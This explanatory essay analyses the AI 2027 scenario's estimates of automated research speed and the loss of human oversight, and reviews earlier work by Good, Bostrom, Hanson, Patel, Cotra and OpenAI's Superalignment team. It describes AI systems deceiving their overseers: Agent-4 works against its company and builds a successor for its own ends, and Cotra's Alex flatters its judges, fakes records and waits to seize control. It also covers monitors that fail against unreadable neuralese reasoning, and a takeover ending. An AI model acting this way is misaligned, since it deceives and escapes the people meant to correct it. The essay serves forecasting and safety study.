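# Automated AI research and the loss of human oversight in the AI 2027 scenario

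## What AI 2027 is and how it measures research speed

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to 2030. Its central event is the automation of AI research. A company uses its AI models to build better models, the better models speed up the work, and within about a year the research moves faster than the people in charge can follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025 as the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. It includes figures for how many copies of each model the company runs, how fast the copies think, and how much faster research goes as a result. Readers can use these figures to ask when people lose oversight, meaning their ability to see what AI systems do, judge it correctly, and stop or change it in time.

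### Authors, method and status

Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and left the company in 2024. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years. The blogger Alexander considers it largely correct, though it expected American limits on chip exports to China nearly two years later than they came. Three others wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo: Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI chips. Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style.

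Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024. The team then worked forward from the present, asking at each step what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis as companies and governments. (The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives different counts, "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers, so the figures are rough.) Each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, because the team considers that the last point where the story is anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most of the loss of oversight happens after that point. Such exercises can reveal moves that a lone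 author would miss, but they are weak evidence about how fast research would go, because the organisers set that speed themselves.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as its authors' best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. It does not recommend the choices its characters make. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the large questions, such as whether the AI systems end up with goals of their own and how far the government gets involved, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details that they knew were each improbable. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of the scenario's AI systems a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

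The authors explained in a November 2025 note that 2027, the year in the title, was their modal (single most likely) year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can be later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail, because the later years together can hold more than half of the probability even if each is less likely than the modal year. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Lifland's median for AI that is broadly better than people was about 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean that about one future in five moves at least that quickly.

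The forecast is less certain from 2027 on. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI systems in the scenario do much of the research that drives those trends, and AI 2027 says events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

### The companies, the models and the two endings

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real firm. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, and its competitors start out three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies and state hackers steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain, and DeepCent, which uses the stolen model for its own research, stays close from then on. Agent-1 is a good assistant for AI research, and Agent-2, which OpenBrain retrains every day, does research engineering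 almost as well as the top human experts. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, meaning that it does the best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard in all the cognitive work of AI research, including choosing what to study. In October 2027, after staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve its own ends, and by 2030 AI systems have killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and then shuts it down, and people keep control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them.

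### The progress multiplier

Developers can improve AI models by using more computing power or by finding better methods for turning a given amount of computing power into capability. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better methods, known as algorithmic progress. Its measure of research speed, the progress multiplier, applies only to algorithmic progress. In the scenario's early 2026, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, meaning that with Agent-1's help, its researchers make as much algorithmic progress in one week as they would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

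*Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), gives a more exact definition by comparing two versions of the same company. The first uses AI systems in its research as they come out, and the second works without help from any AI system from after 2024. The multiplier is the number N for which N weeks in the second company yield as much algorithmic progress as one week in the first. The second company may still run experiments on AI models and use them for fixed jobs such as producing training data, but it may not use them to think up experiments or write their code. Its human staff and computing power grow along their historical trends. Without this condition, a firm could raise its multiplier simply by dismissing the people its AI had replaced. Nobody can observe both versions of the same company, so every value of N is an estimate.

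The measure covers the whole research process, including the time that experiments take to run. If an AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute and the experiment then runs on the company's chips for a week, the measure includes that week. The multiplier can therefore be far lower than the speed at which the AI itself works. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed. AI 2027 equates this workforce with 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster.

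The multiplier leaves out the growth of computing power, so AI progress as a whole speeds up by less. If research and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of m makes total progress about (m + 1)/2 times as fast as before. A multiplier of 4 gives 2.5 and a multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which AI 2027 rounds to 2 and 5.

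The multiplier is also a relative measure. A multiplier of 100 means that research makes the same progress in a hundredth of the time, but there may be little progress left to make. AI 2027 gives an example in which, with ordinary human research, the computing cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 (OpenAI's model of 2023) has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would at first halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the faster researchers would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days. How long the rapid progress lasts therefore depends on how much is left to discover, which the multiplier doesn't measure.

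The table gives the scenario's figures for OpenBrain. A dash marks a number that the authors do not state for that month.

| Month in the scenario | Model | Copies | Thinking speed (human = 1) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | – | – | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | – | – | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | – | 10 |
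| August 2027 | Agent-3 | – | – | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 | 50 |

The two fifties in the last row measure different things. Thinking speed is how fast each copy of Agent-4 thinks, and each copy does a year of thinking in a week. The multiplier measures the company's results, and OpenBrain also achieves a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week. Either number could change without the other. For example, more chips for experiments would raise the multiplier but not thinking speed.

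The numbers of copies are less certain than they look. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another of the supplements, gives the same multipliers of 4, 10 and 50 for the first three quarters of 2027 but puts the number of copies at 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000. A company can run fewer copies faster or more copies slower on the same chips, so each series is only one reasonable choice. The multipliers are also the authors' estimates, based largely on judgement and small surveys.

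### What oversight consists of

People who oversee this kind of research have to see the work, judge it, and decide what to do in time to change the outcome. They can fail at any one of these even if they succeed at the others.

In AI 2027, human oversight is difficult partly because the AIs produce so much work. Two hundred thousand copies of Agent-3, running at 30 times human speed, do as much thinking in an hour as six million people, and Agent-4's copies in September do as much as fifteen million. People look at a small minority of Agent-3's output, and older models monitor the rest.

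How well people can follow a model's reasoning also depends on the form it takes. Current language models reason largely in a chain of thought, a text that the model writes before it answers or acts. A model computes in a fixed series of layers, so reasoning that takes more steps than there are layers has to be written out as text and read back in as input. People can read this text too, and researchers have often learned a good deal about a model's reasoning from it. But text carries little information compared with what passes between the layers. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and word-parts, each one carries about 16.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000). That is about as much as a single number inside the model, and the layers pass thousands of such numbers to one another at every step. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers, with Agent-2's help, find a way in March 2027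 to feed those numbers straight back into the early layers. AI 2027 calls the result neuralese. It may carry over 1,000 times more information than text, but people cannot read it. They have to ask the model for a translation or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools.

AI 2027 acknowledges that its story depends heavily on neuralese. It says that no leading company was known to use neuralese in its best models as of April 2025, probably because the gain was still too small to justify the slower training. If the first AI systems to automate AI research still think in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning, AI 2027 expects that bad goals will be much easier to notice and that the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

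An overseer may be unable to judge an AI's work even after reading every word of it. People need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work. They also need skill, in particular what researchers call research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it as how fast a researcher learns from experiments. Code can be tested, but the worth of a research direction may show only after months, so taste is hard to train into a model and hard to check from outside. In January 2027, Agent-2 has about as much taste as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Through June, the best human researchers still contribute some taste that the models lack. By September, Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research as a whole, and from then on people are assessing choices they would not have known how to make.

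The multiplier most directly affects whether a board or a government can decide in time. Even if it can see the work clearly and judge it soundly, it needs days or weeks to meet, hear both sides and act. During a month of deliberation, algorithmic progress advances by six weeks' worth with a multiplier of 1.5 and by about four years' worth with a multiplier of 50.

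## Before 2025: ideas about fast copies and supervising them

*AI 2027* combines two older lines of thought. Since 1965, writers have argued that machines able to do research would improve and multiply, and later writers added that the copies would form organisations more productive than any human staff. Others, mostly in the 2020s, asked how people could supervise such research once they could no longer follow it.

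### From one machine to a workforce

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to an article in Gizmodo, people who quote this conclusion usually leave out the condition. Under that condition, people would rely on the machine for advice on controlling it, and they would need some other way to tell whether the advice was honest.

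Good's argument requires only one machine. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could outthink people. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for a reading group, defines them. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice. OpenBrain's workforce in September 2027 has all three advantages.

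Extra speed and extra workers have different uses. Bostrom, in a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, imagined a brain emulation (a computer model of a person's brain) that ran ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He thought collective intelligence worked best on problems with parts that workers can solve in parallel and verify independently. AI research fits that description only partly, because a company can run a thousand small experiments at once but needs the results to decide what to try next.

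The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), described an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". An employer trains one em to do a job and copies it a million times. Ems run at different speeds to suit their tasks, and the economy may double every few weeks. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, explains that a fast em with three years to work on a problem will always beat a person with one day. Hanson's workers still have human minds, so a manager with enough time could hope to understand them, but there is no such assurance with copies of a trained AI model.

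### Why copies might outperform staff

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied these ideas to a company in which AI systems hold every job, including the managers'. He published the essay on 31 January 2025, two months before *AI 2027*, and was only 25 per cent sure that it roughly described how such firms would work.

A company that wants a thousand excellent engineers today has to find and hire them, then wait while they learn its systems. With AI, it could train one AI engineer and copy it, along with its judgement and unwritten knowledge. It could spend far more on that training than on any person's, because every copy would benefit. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. Patel extends the idea to management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could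 replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every change to the company's code. AI managers would then be checking AI workers with the same training as themselves.

Copies could also share memories. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom, who imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format for memories, which Bostrom thought the first brain emulations would lack. Patel goes further and describes merging, in which a central model sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they have learned, through written summaries, through the number vectors inside the models, or through direct changes to its own weights (the numbers a model acquires in training).

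Patel expects almost no miscommunication in such a firm, although a footnote suggests that its AIs may still do better if they communicate in separate symbols, as people do with words. A narrow channel forces a system to compress what it has learned into something useful. But the symbols need not belong to any human language, so people might be unable to read the firm's internal messages whether or not the AIs use symbols.

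Bostrom also pointed out that computer chips don't tire after a few hours or decline after a few decades, as brains do. A company that has trained one good AI worker can expand cheaply, because it needs only more computing power to run another. Patel concludes that firms would spend the most on roles where better decisions are worth the most, and suggests that it might be sensible to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for an AI chief executive of Google.

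More workers may not bring proportionally more discoveries. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a reader, Phil Goetz, reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Goetz blamed this on the scientific community being unable to absorb its own output, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Goetz's figures came from counts of notable advances, which are a poor basis for choosing between these explanations. Either problem could also affect AI researchers. Shared memory might help them absorb each other's findings, but it wouldn't make the remaining discoveries easier.

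Copies also share blind spots. If a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, three reviewers who make mistakes independently will all miss it one time in a thousand. Copies that fail on exactly the same cases will all miss it one time in ten, and adding more copies won't lower that rate. Human groups benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, although *Superintelligence 5* raises the possibility that a single fast system could also vary its approach between attempts.

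How serious the copies' shared blind spots are depends on how many different originals there are. According to *Reason*, Hanson expected at most about 1,000 scanned people to supply the whole em economy and thought they would provide enough variety. AI companies might have far fewer originals. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. About ten minds would then decide almost everything. Patel does not discuss shared blind spots, but *AI 2027* allows for lost diversity in its estimate of research speed.

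Bostrom's "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with the same goal, avoids the conflicts of purpose that slow human organisations, but it would also lack dissenters if the goal were wrong. Patel expects AI employees to serve the firm's interests faithfully, but sees a worse problem between the AI managers, who know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". Profits and losses would still be a slow outside check, though a weaker one for a company like OpenBrain, which for months uses its best models only for its own research.

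### Cotra's account of failing supervision

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a similar gap between people and AI workers. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* tells the story of a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do a scientist's work on a computer. Alex is rewarded when human judges or automatic measures rate its work highly. Because the judges make systematic mistakes, Alex can sometimes get a higher reward by telling them what they want to hear than by telling the truth. Cotra expects the training to produce a model that understands this and exploits it. More careful judges and extra tests would remove many kinds of bad behaviour, but would also give Alex a reason to learn what the new judges miss.

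Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work. It has enough chips because training a large model takes so much more computing power than running one copy. The copies also work much faster than people, which Cotra explains with a rough calculation. About ten of the best chips of 2021 could match one estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15 operations per second. Storing as much information as a brain, about 10^14 bytes, would take about a thousand. Those thousand chips would have roughly a hundred times the brain's computing power, so they could use each stored number about a hundred times as often per second as a brain uses each connection between neurons. The estimates for the brain are very uncertain, but the calculation is a reason to expect that even a model as large as a brain could run fast.

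The copies become more numerous and more capable by designing better chips, earning money to buy more, and improving their own methods. Magma's researchers are soon like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can ask whether profits are rising or people seem better off, but they can't judge an individual decision, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter. They therefore reward Alex based on crude measures of results, which it could eventually fake by altering the records. Cotra expects that penalising Alex for an early attempt to seize control would make it more patient.

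People do most of the checking in this scenario, and they have no reliable way to find their own mistakes. Cotra considers giving copies of Alex an incentive to expose one another's lies, but warns that all such schemes need significant caution. Other models almost as intelligent as Alex might supervise it better than people could, but the company might have little time to make this work before the models became too capable to control.

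Cotra presents the story as conditional on companies racing ahead, this kind of training being enough to automate research, and companies taking only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra mainly expected slower progress with a wider range of models. Many machine-learning researchers thought that companies would find and fix dangerous behaviour as they had fixed other faults. Cotra replied that a model that had become safe could look the same for years as one that had learned to pass the tests. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said that people would have to choose between checking everything, which would slow the research down, and relying on the AIs' work, which would give the AIs the power to take over.

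### The plan to use AI as a supervisor

In July 2023 OpenAI proposed using AI to help people supervise stronger AI. Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the effort to make AI systems follow human intent), and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, set out the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align more capable systems. OpenAI gave them four years and 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

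Leike explained the reasoning on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2023, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*). The aim was for AI to do 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks in alignment research. If human time limits the work, a team whose people do one task in a hundred can get through up to a hundred times as much, or up to a thousand times as much if they do one in a thousand. People would also do less and less of the research themselves, so the plan needed a way for them to judge work they hadn't done.

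Leike argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. People can often recognise a good paper that they could not have written. They may also miss a bug but confirm it once somebody points it out. The team would therefore train a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's work. A person working with a critic could supervise a stronger model, and people could then use stronger assistants to supervise harder work.

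Leike also described a way to test the critic. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good answer, train a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and separately ask the model for a critique. If the model can tell the two apart but its critiques leave out the flaw, people who rely on those critiques are missing problems that the model can detect.

Filan objected that the team might accidentally train critics whose criticism merely sounds good. People would approve that criticism, use it to train the next critic, and get better at finding only what already looked wrong to them. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key questions for the method. Leike suggested that the team could measure the effect by deliberately training deceptive models and seeing whether its methods caught them. Human experts couldn't just supply the right answers, because alignment researchers disagree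 about so much. An AI assistant couldn't make up for a complete lack of expertise either. In a preliminary experiment, people who couldn't program didn't know what to ask an assistant about faults in code.

In this plan, a person with an AI assistant does the checking. The team would check the assistant with tests kept out of training, including searches for suspicious patterns inside the model. Leike accepted that nobody could look at all the work of millions of virtual researchers, but he wanted people to keep following, at a high level, what the AIs were trying to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. OpenAI did not complete the four-year programme. The Blaze reported that both leaders left in May 2024 and the company disbanded the team. Leike said that safety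 had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### What AI 2027 added

Alexander acknowledged on Astral Codex Ten that *AI 2027* was not the first scenario of its kind, but thought it was more detailed and showed more of its reasoning. *AI 2027* openly borrows earlier ideas. OpenBrain follows the Leike and Sutskever plan, and the advantages of its AI workforce include copying and merging.

AI 2027 added dates to these ideas. Leike's deadline was mid-2027, and in the scenario OpenBrain tries to align Agent-3 in April 2027 and has Agent-4 by September. Leike told Filan that large training runs usually take a few months, and he expected this delay to help because people could use an automated researcher for a while before it helped to produce a much more capable successor. The scenario removes that delay because OpenBrain trains its models almost continuously.

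*AI 2027* gives the number of copies in particular months, whereas Cotra had written of hundreds of thousands or millions. OpenBrain's AI workforce has its own subdivisions and managers, with the human staff above them. Each model helps to supervise its successor, so Agent-2 monitors Agent-3 and Agent-3 monitors Agent-4. Human control then depends on each older model being able to understand the newer one and report honestly on it, but in September 2027 Agent-3 can no longer follow Agent-4's reasoning.

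## April 2025: how the authors arrive at a fifty-fold speed-up

In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a progress multiplier of 50 in September 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain this figure in *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how quickly AI would advance once a company had a superhuman coder.

The forecast helped the team space out the story's milestones, but otherwise it mainly set out their reasoning. They did not calculate the speed first and then write the story around it. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, the AXRP episode on AI 2027, that making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The arithmetic therefore shows why the authors found such speeds believable, but it isn't an independent test of them.

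### From years of human work to months

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. For each one, they estimate the progress multiplier that AI of that level would give and how long the company's researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more chips.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Month in the scenario |
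|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best person at AI research) | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (much better than the best person at every cognitive task) | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

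The authors base the four-year estimate on several possibilities. They give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or nearly one. They give a 25 per cent chance that it would need only new training tasks, which would take people about two years to build. The remaining 60 per cent covers cases in which the training would need much more computing power or a scientific advance, each of which would take about five years.

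The authors get the 19 years by assuming that research gets harder as it accumulates. They count about 10 years' worth of research up to the point where AI can replace a typical company researcher, and 5 more to reach the superhuman researcher, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, which adds 19 years. If reaching the superhuman researcher took 10 more years' worth of research instead of 5, the same formula would give 60 years for the next gap.

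A simulation then converts human time into calendar time, with the multiplier rising exponentially from one milestone to the next. Four years of human research would take about ten months with a multiplier of 5 and two months with a multiplier of 25. The simulated median for the step from coder to researcher is 0.3 years, a little under four months. The median for the next step is also 0.3 years, but its 80 per cent interval runs from about two weeks to 56 years. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, whom the authors asked for estimates, expected slower progress, with combined medians of about six and a half months for the first of these steps and a year for the second.

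Lifland told Filan that the human-only times were rougher estimates than the multipliers, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about those times. But the multipliers are uncertain too, and the simulation uses a single fixed value for each. The intervals for the dates, though wide, therefore leave out the uncertainty about the multipliers, which is important.

### Why a superhuman coder gives only 5

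Under the full definition of a superhuman coder, a company must be able to run 30 agents for every human researcher on 5 per cent of its computing power, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Because the agents also outnumber the human coders and all match the best one, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that writing code becomes about 100 times faster.

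Research as a whole speeds up much less. Somebody still has to think of an experiment, decide that it is worth running, and work out what the result means, and the chips still need time to run it. If coding took up half of a project's time, making it instant would only double the project's speed.

The authors expect more than a doubling because a company that can produce code quickly could also use its chips better. The largest effect comes from concentrating the chips on one project. A team that normally gets 20 per cent of the chips might work only 1.5 times as fast today if it got them all, because they would sit idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. If the next experiment were ready almost at once, the team could work about five times as fast, and the company could put all its chips into its most valuable project for a while. The authors estimate that this would speed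 up research by 1.5 to 3 times.

Companies could also redesign experiments to need fewer chips, or favour research that already needs few, for a further factor of 1.2 to 2. Reducing waste gives another factor of 1.2 to 2. At leading companies, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching, whereas AI coders could look for bugs before every run, watch the run, and stop it once the answer was clear. More elaborate experiments, which test several variables at once, give a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Because the AI copies share blind spots, the authors then multiply by 0.8 to 1.

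Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the ranges gives 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89, or about 5.8. The authors report the same figure, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.4 to 10. They round it down to 5 and call the result just a guess. The estimate leaves out any help the coder might give in choosing experiments, which would raise it, but the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the superhuman researcher. In the scenario, Agent-3 starts with a multiplier of 4.

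More coders would not raise the figure by much. Lifland recalled to Filan that, in the team's later model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only about 15 times, because the company would still have the same chips for experiments and the same judgement about which experiments to run.

### How the researcher's multiplier becomes 25

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments and interprets the results. To estimate its effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that OpenBrain replaces all its researchers with digital copies of themselves that finish tasks 30 times faster. The number of chips stays the same, so each copy has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thinking.

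The authors used two informal polls to estimate how much a shortage of computing power would slow research. On Twitter, 185 respondents estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much computing power. About a quarter expected to gain less than 20 per cent, 37 per cent expected to more than double their speed, and the median fell somewhere between. On Slack, six AI safety researchers answered the same question and also estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. Their median answer to the second question was 0.6 times their current speed. The authors lowered this to 0.4 because researchers at leading companies probably depend more on large experiments.

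The authors then extended the estimate from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth. If every tenfold cut multiplies speed by 0.4, a thirtyfold cut multiplies it by 0.4 to the power of 1.48 (the base-10 logarithm of 30). They give the result as 22 per cent, but the formula gives about 26. Thirty times the speed at 22 per cent efficiency is a speed-up of about 7, and at 26 per cent it is nearly 8.

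The choice of 0.4 matters far more than this slip. The formula gives 7 with 0.4, but it would give 14 with the Slack poll's median of 0.6 and about 3 with the poll's lowest answer, 0.2. If research slowed in exact proportion to computing power, the copies would gain nothing by working faster. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 because AI systems can work around the clock, but Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7.

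The superhuman researchers also outnumber the human staff 30 to 1. Extra workers help less than extra speed when everyone is waiting for the same chips, but they can design each experiment more carefully, analyse it more thoroughly, and pursue theory and other work that needs few chips. The authors brainstormed such uses and settled on a factor of 3, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.

The authors next adjust for skill, because every copy is as good as the best human researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if everybody were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Eight people answered, and their median estimate was 6.25 times as fast. A real company already has some top researchers, so the authors counted only half of the gain on a logarithmic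 scale, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

Finally, they reduced the total because near-identical copies may all miss the same things. They called this a wild guess and gave a range of 0.25 to 0.95 (0.28 to 0.95 in another passage).

| Change from today's company | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster with the same chips | 30 × 0.22 | 7 | Polls of 185 and 6 people, adjusted by judgement |
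| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 52 | Survey of 8 people |
| The workers are less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 | Guess |

The 90 per cent interval around 26 runs from 8 to 139. OpenBrain would need about six and a half weeks to make a year's worth of algorithmic progress at the lower end, and less than three days at the upper end. At the slower pace, a committee might have time to meet and make a decision before the research had moved far.

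### Two other estimates of the same number

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried extending the list of effects they had used for the coder. Their additions included factors of 2 to 8 for research taste from more thinking and 1.5 to 5 for research taste from better thinking. The product was 417, with a 90 per cent interval of 130 to 1,900. They set it aside because it felt too high. They may be right to distrust it, but the coder's figure of 5 comes from the same kind of list, so there is reason to distrust that too.

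Another estimate used a survey by Tom Davidson, who models the speed of AI progress, and colleagues. In March 2024 they asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing as usual. The respondents expected overall AI progress to be between 1.5 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because only about half of progress comes from algorithms, then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI researchers in their forecast all match the best human researcher. This gave a 24-fold speed-up, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 112.

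The same five people also estimated individual effects, such as fewer bugs and better priorities. Multiplied together, those answers averaged 14, almost three times their direct estimate of 5. People may count some gains twice when they consider each effect separately, which would help explain the 417.

The authors were surprised that their main calculation and Davidson's survey gave such similar answers, and they settled on 25. However, the two estimates aren't independent, because both use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. The survey estimate also has no reduction for lost diversity. Multiplying it by about 0.5, the middle of the main calculation's range for that reduction, would cut it from 24 to 12.

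### From 25 to 250, with 50 on the way

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above the best human researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above a typical colleague. Their eight respondents had also estimated how much faster a company would progress if everyone had the best researcher's taste but not their engineering skill. The median answer was 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this lower number because engineering would no longer be holding the company back. Since the gap is twice as large, they apply 3.25 twice to get 10.6, round that to 10, and multiply by 25 to reach 250.

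This assumes that better taste keeps speeding up progress well beyond the human range. The authors argue that large differences remain even among the best people, that companies pay their top researchers accordingly, and that human brains are unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence. They guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. But the survey respondents compared people only with other people, so their answers can't show whether the pattern continues beyond the human range.

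The scenario's 50 lies between these two milestones, about 30 per cent of the way from 25 to 250 on a logarithmic scale (log 2 divided by log 10). The date also fits, because *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 25 in August and reaches the 250 milestone in November, and steady exponential growth between them would give about 54 in September. The authors estimate that an AI that only matched the best human researcher in skill would give a multiplier of 25, even with all its advantages in speed and numbers, so the doubling to 50 depends on Agent-4 being more skilled than any person.

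### Why 300,000 fast copies give only 50

In September 2027 each copy of Agent-4 also thinks 50 times faster than a person, but the match with the progress multiplier is a coincidence. In the main calculation, 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, can do 900 times as much work, but before any adjustment for skill or diversity this makes progress only 7 × 3, or 21, times faster. Between March and September 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce goes from doing the thinking of 6 million people to that of 15 million. That is only a 2.5-fold increase, while the multiplier rises from 4 to 50, so most of the rise has to come from better choices about what to do.

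A shortage of chips therefore slows discoveries, but the copies can still produce plans, code and analysis while they wait for results. The people overseeing the work need to check all of it.

OpenBrain could run more copies, but it would have to take the chips from something else. Dean projects that in the third quarter of 2027 the leading company will have computing power equal to 12 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. About 6 per cent of it will run the AI researchers and 28 per cent will run their experiments. The share for experiments grows from 4 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent at the end of 2027, but the share for running AI researchers stays at 6 per cent throughout 2027. Dean expects that raising the researchers' share would leave the company with plenty of researchers and too few chips for their experiments. These shares are guesses, and Dean labels that part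 of the supplement exploratory.

The company also has to choose between more copies and faster ones. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the model's weights and the stored context of every copy it is running from memory. Copies that run together can share one reading of the weights, so large groups use the chips more efficiently, but each copy works more slowly.

Dean considers two extreme ways of using 1,000 chips of a type the company might design for itself by 2027. If each chip holds the whole model and runs 440 copies, the company gets 440,000 copies that each produce 45 tokens a second, perhaps three or four times human thinking speed. If each group of ten chips shares one model and runs ten copies, the company gets 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, or about 100 times human speed. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total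 output by 93 per cent, from roughly 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

Dean assumes that the company values speed and the number of copies about equally, and so chooses something in between. The takeoff forecast gives a reason to favour speed, since in it a thirtyfold gain in speed is worth 7 and a thirtyfold gain in the number of copies is worth 3. Dean expects the balance to shift somewhat towards speed in 2028, as additional copies become less useful.

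One copy of an AI doesn't necessarily count as one worker. The scenario's figures for March 2027 imply four copies of Agent-3 per human coder, although a footnote in *AI 2027* puts the number at about eight.

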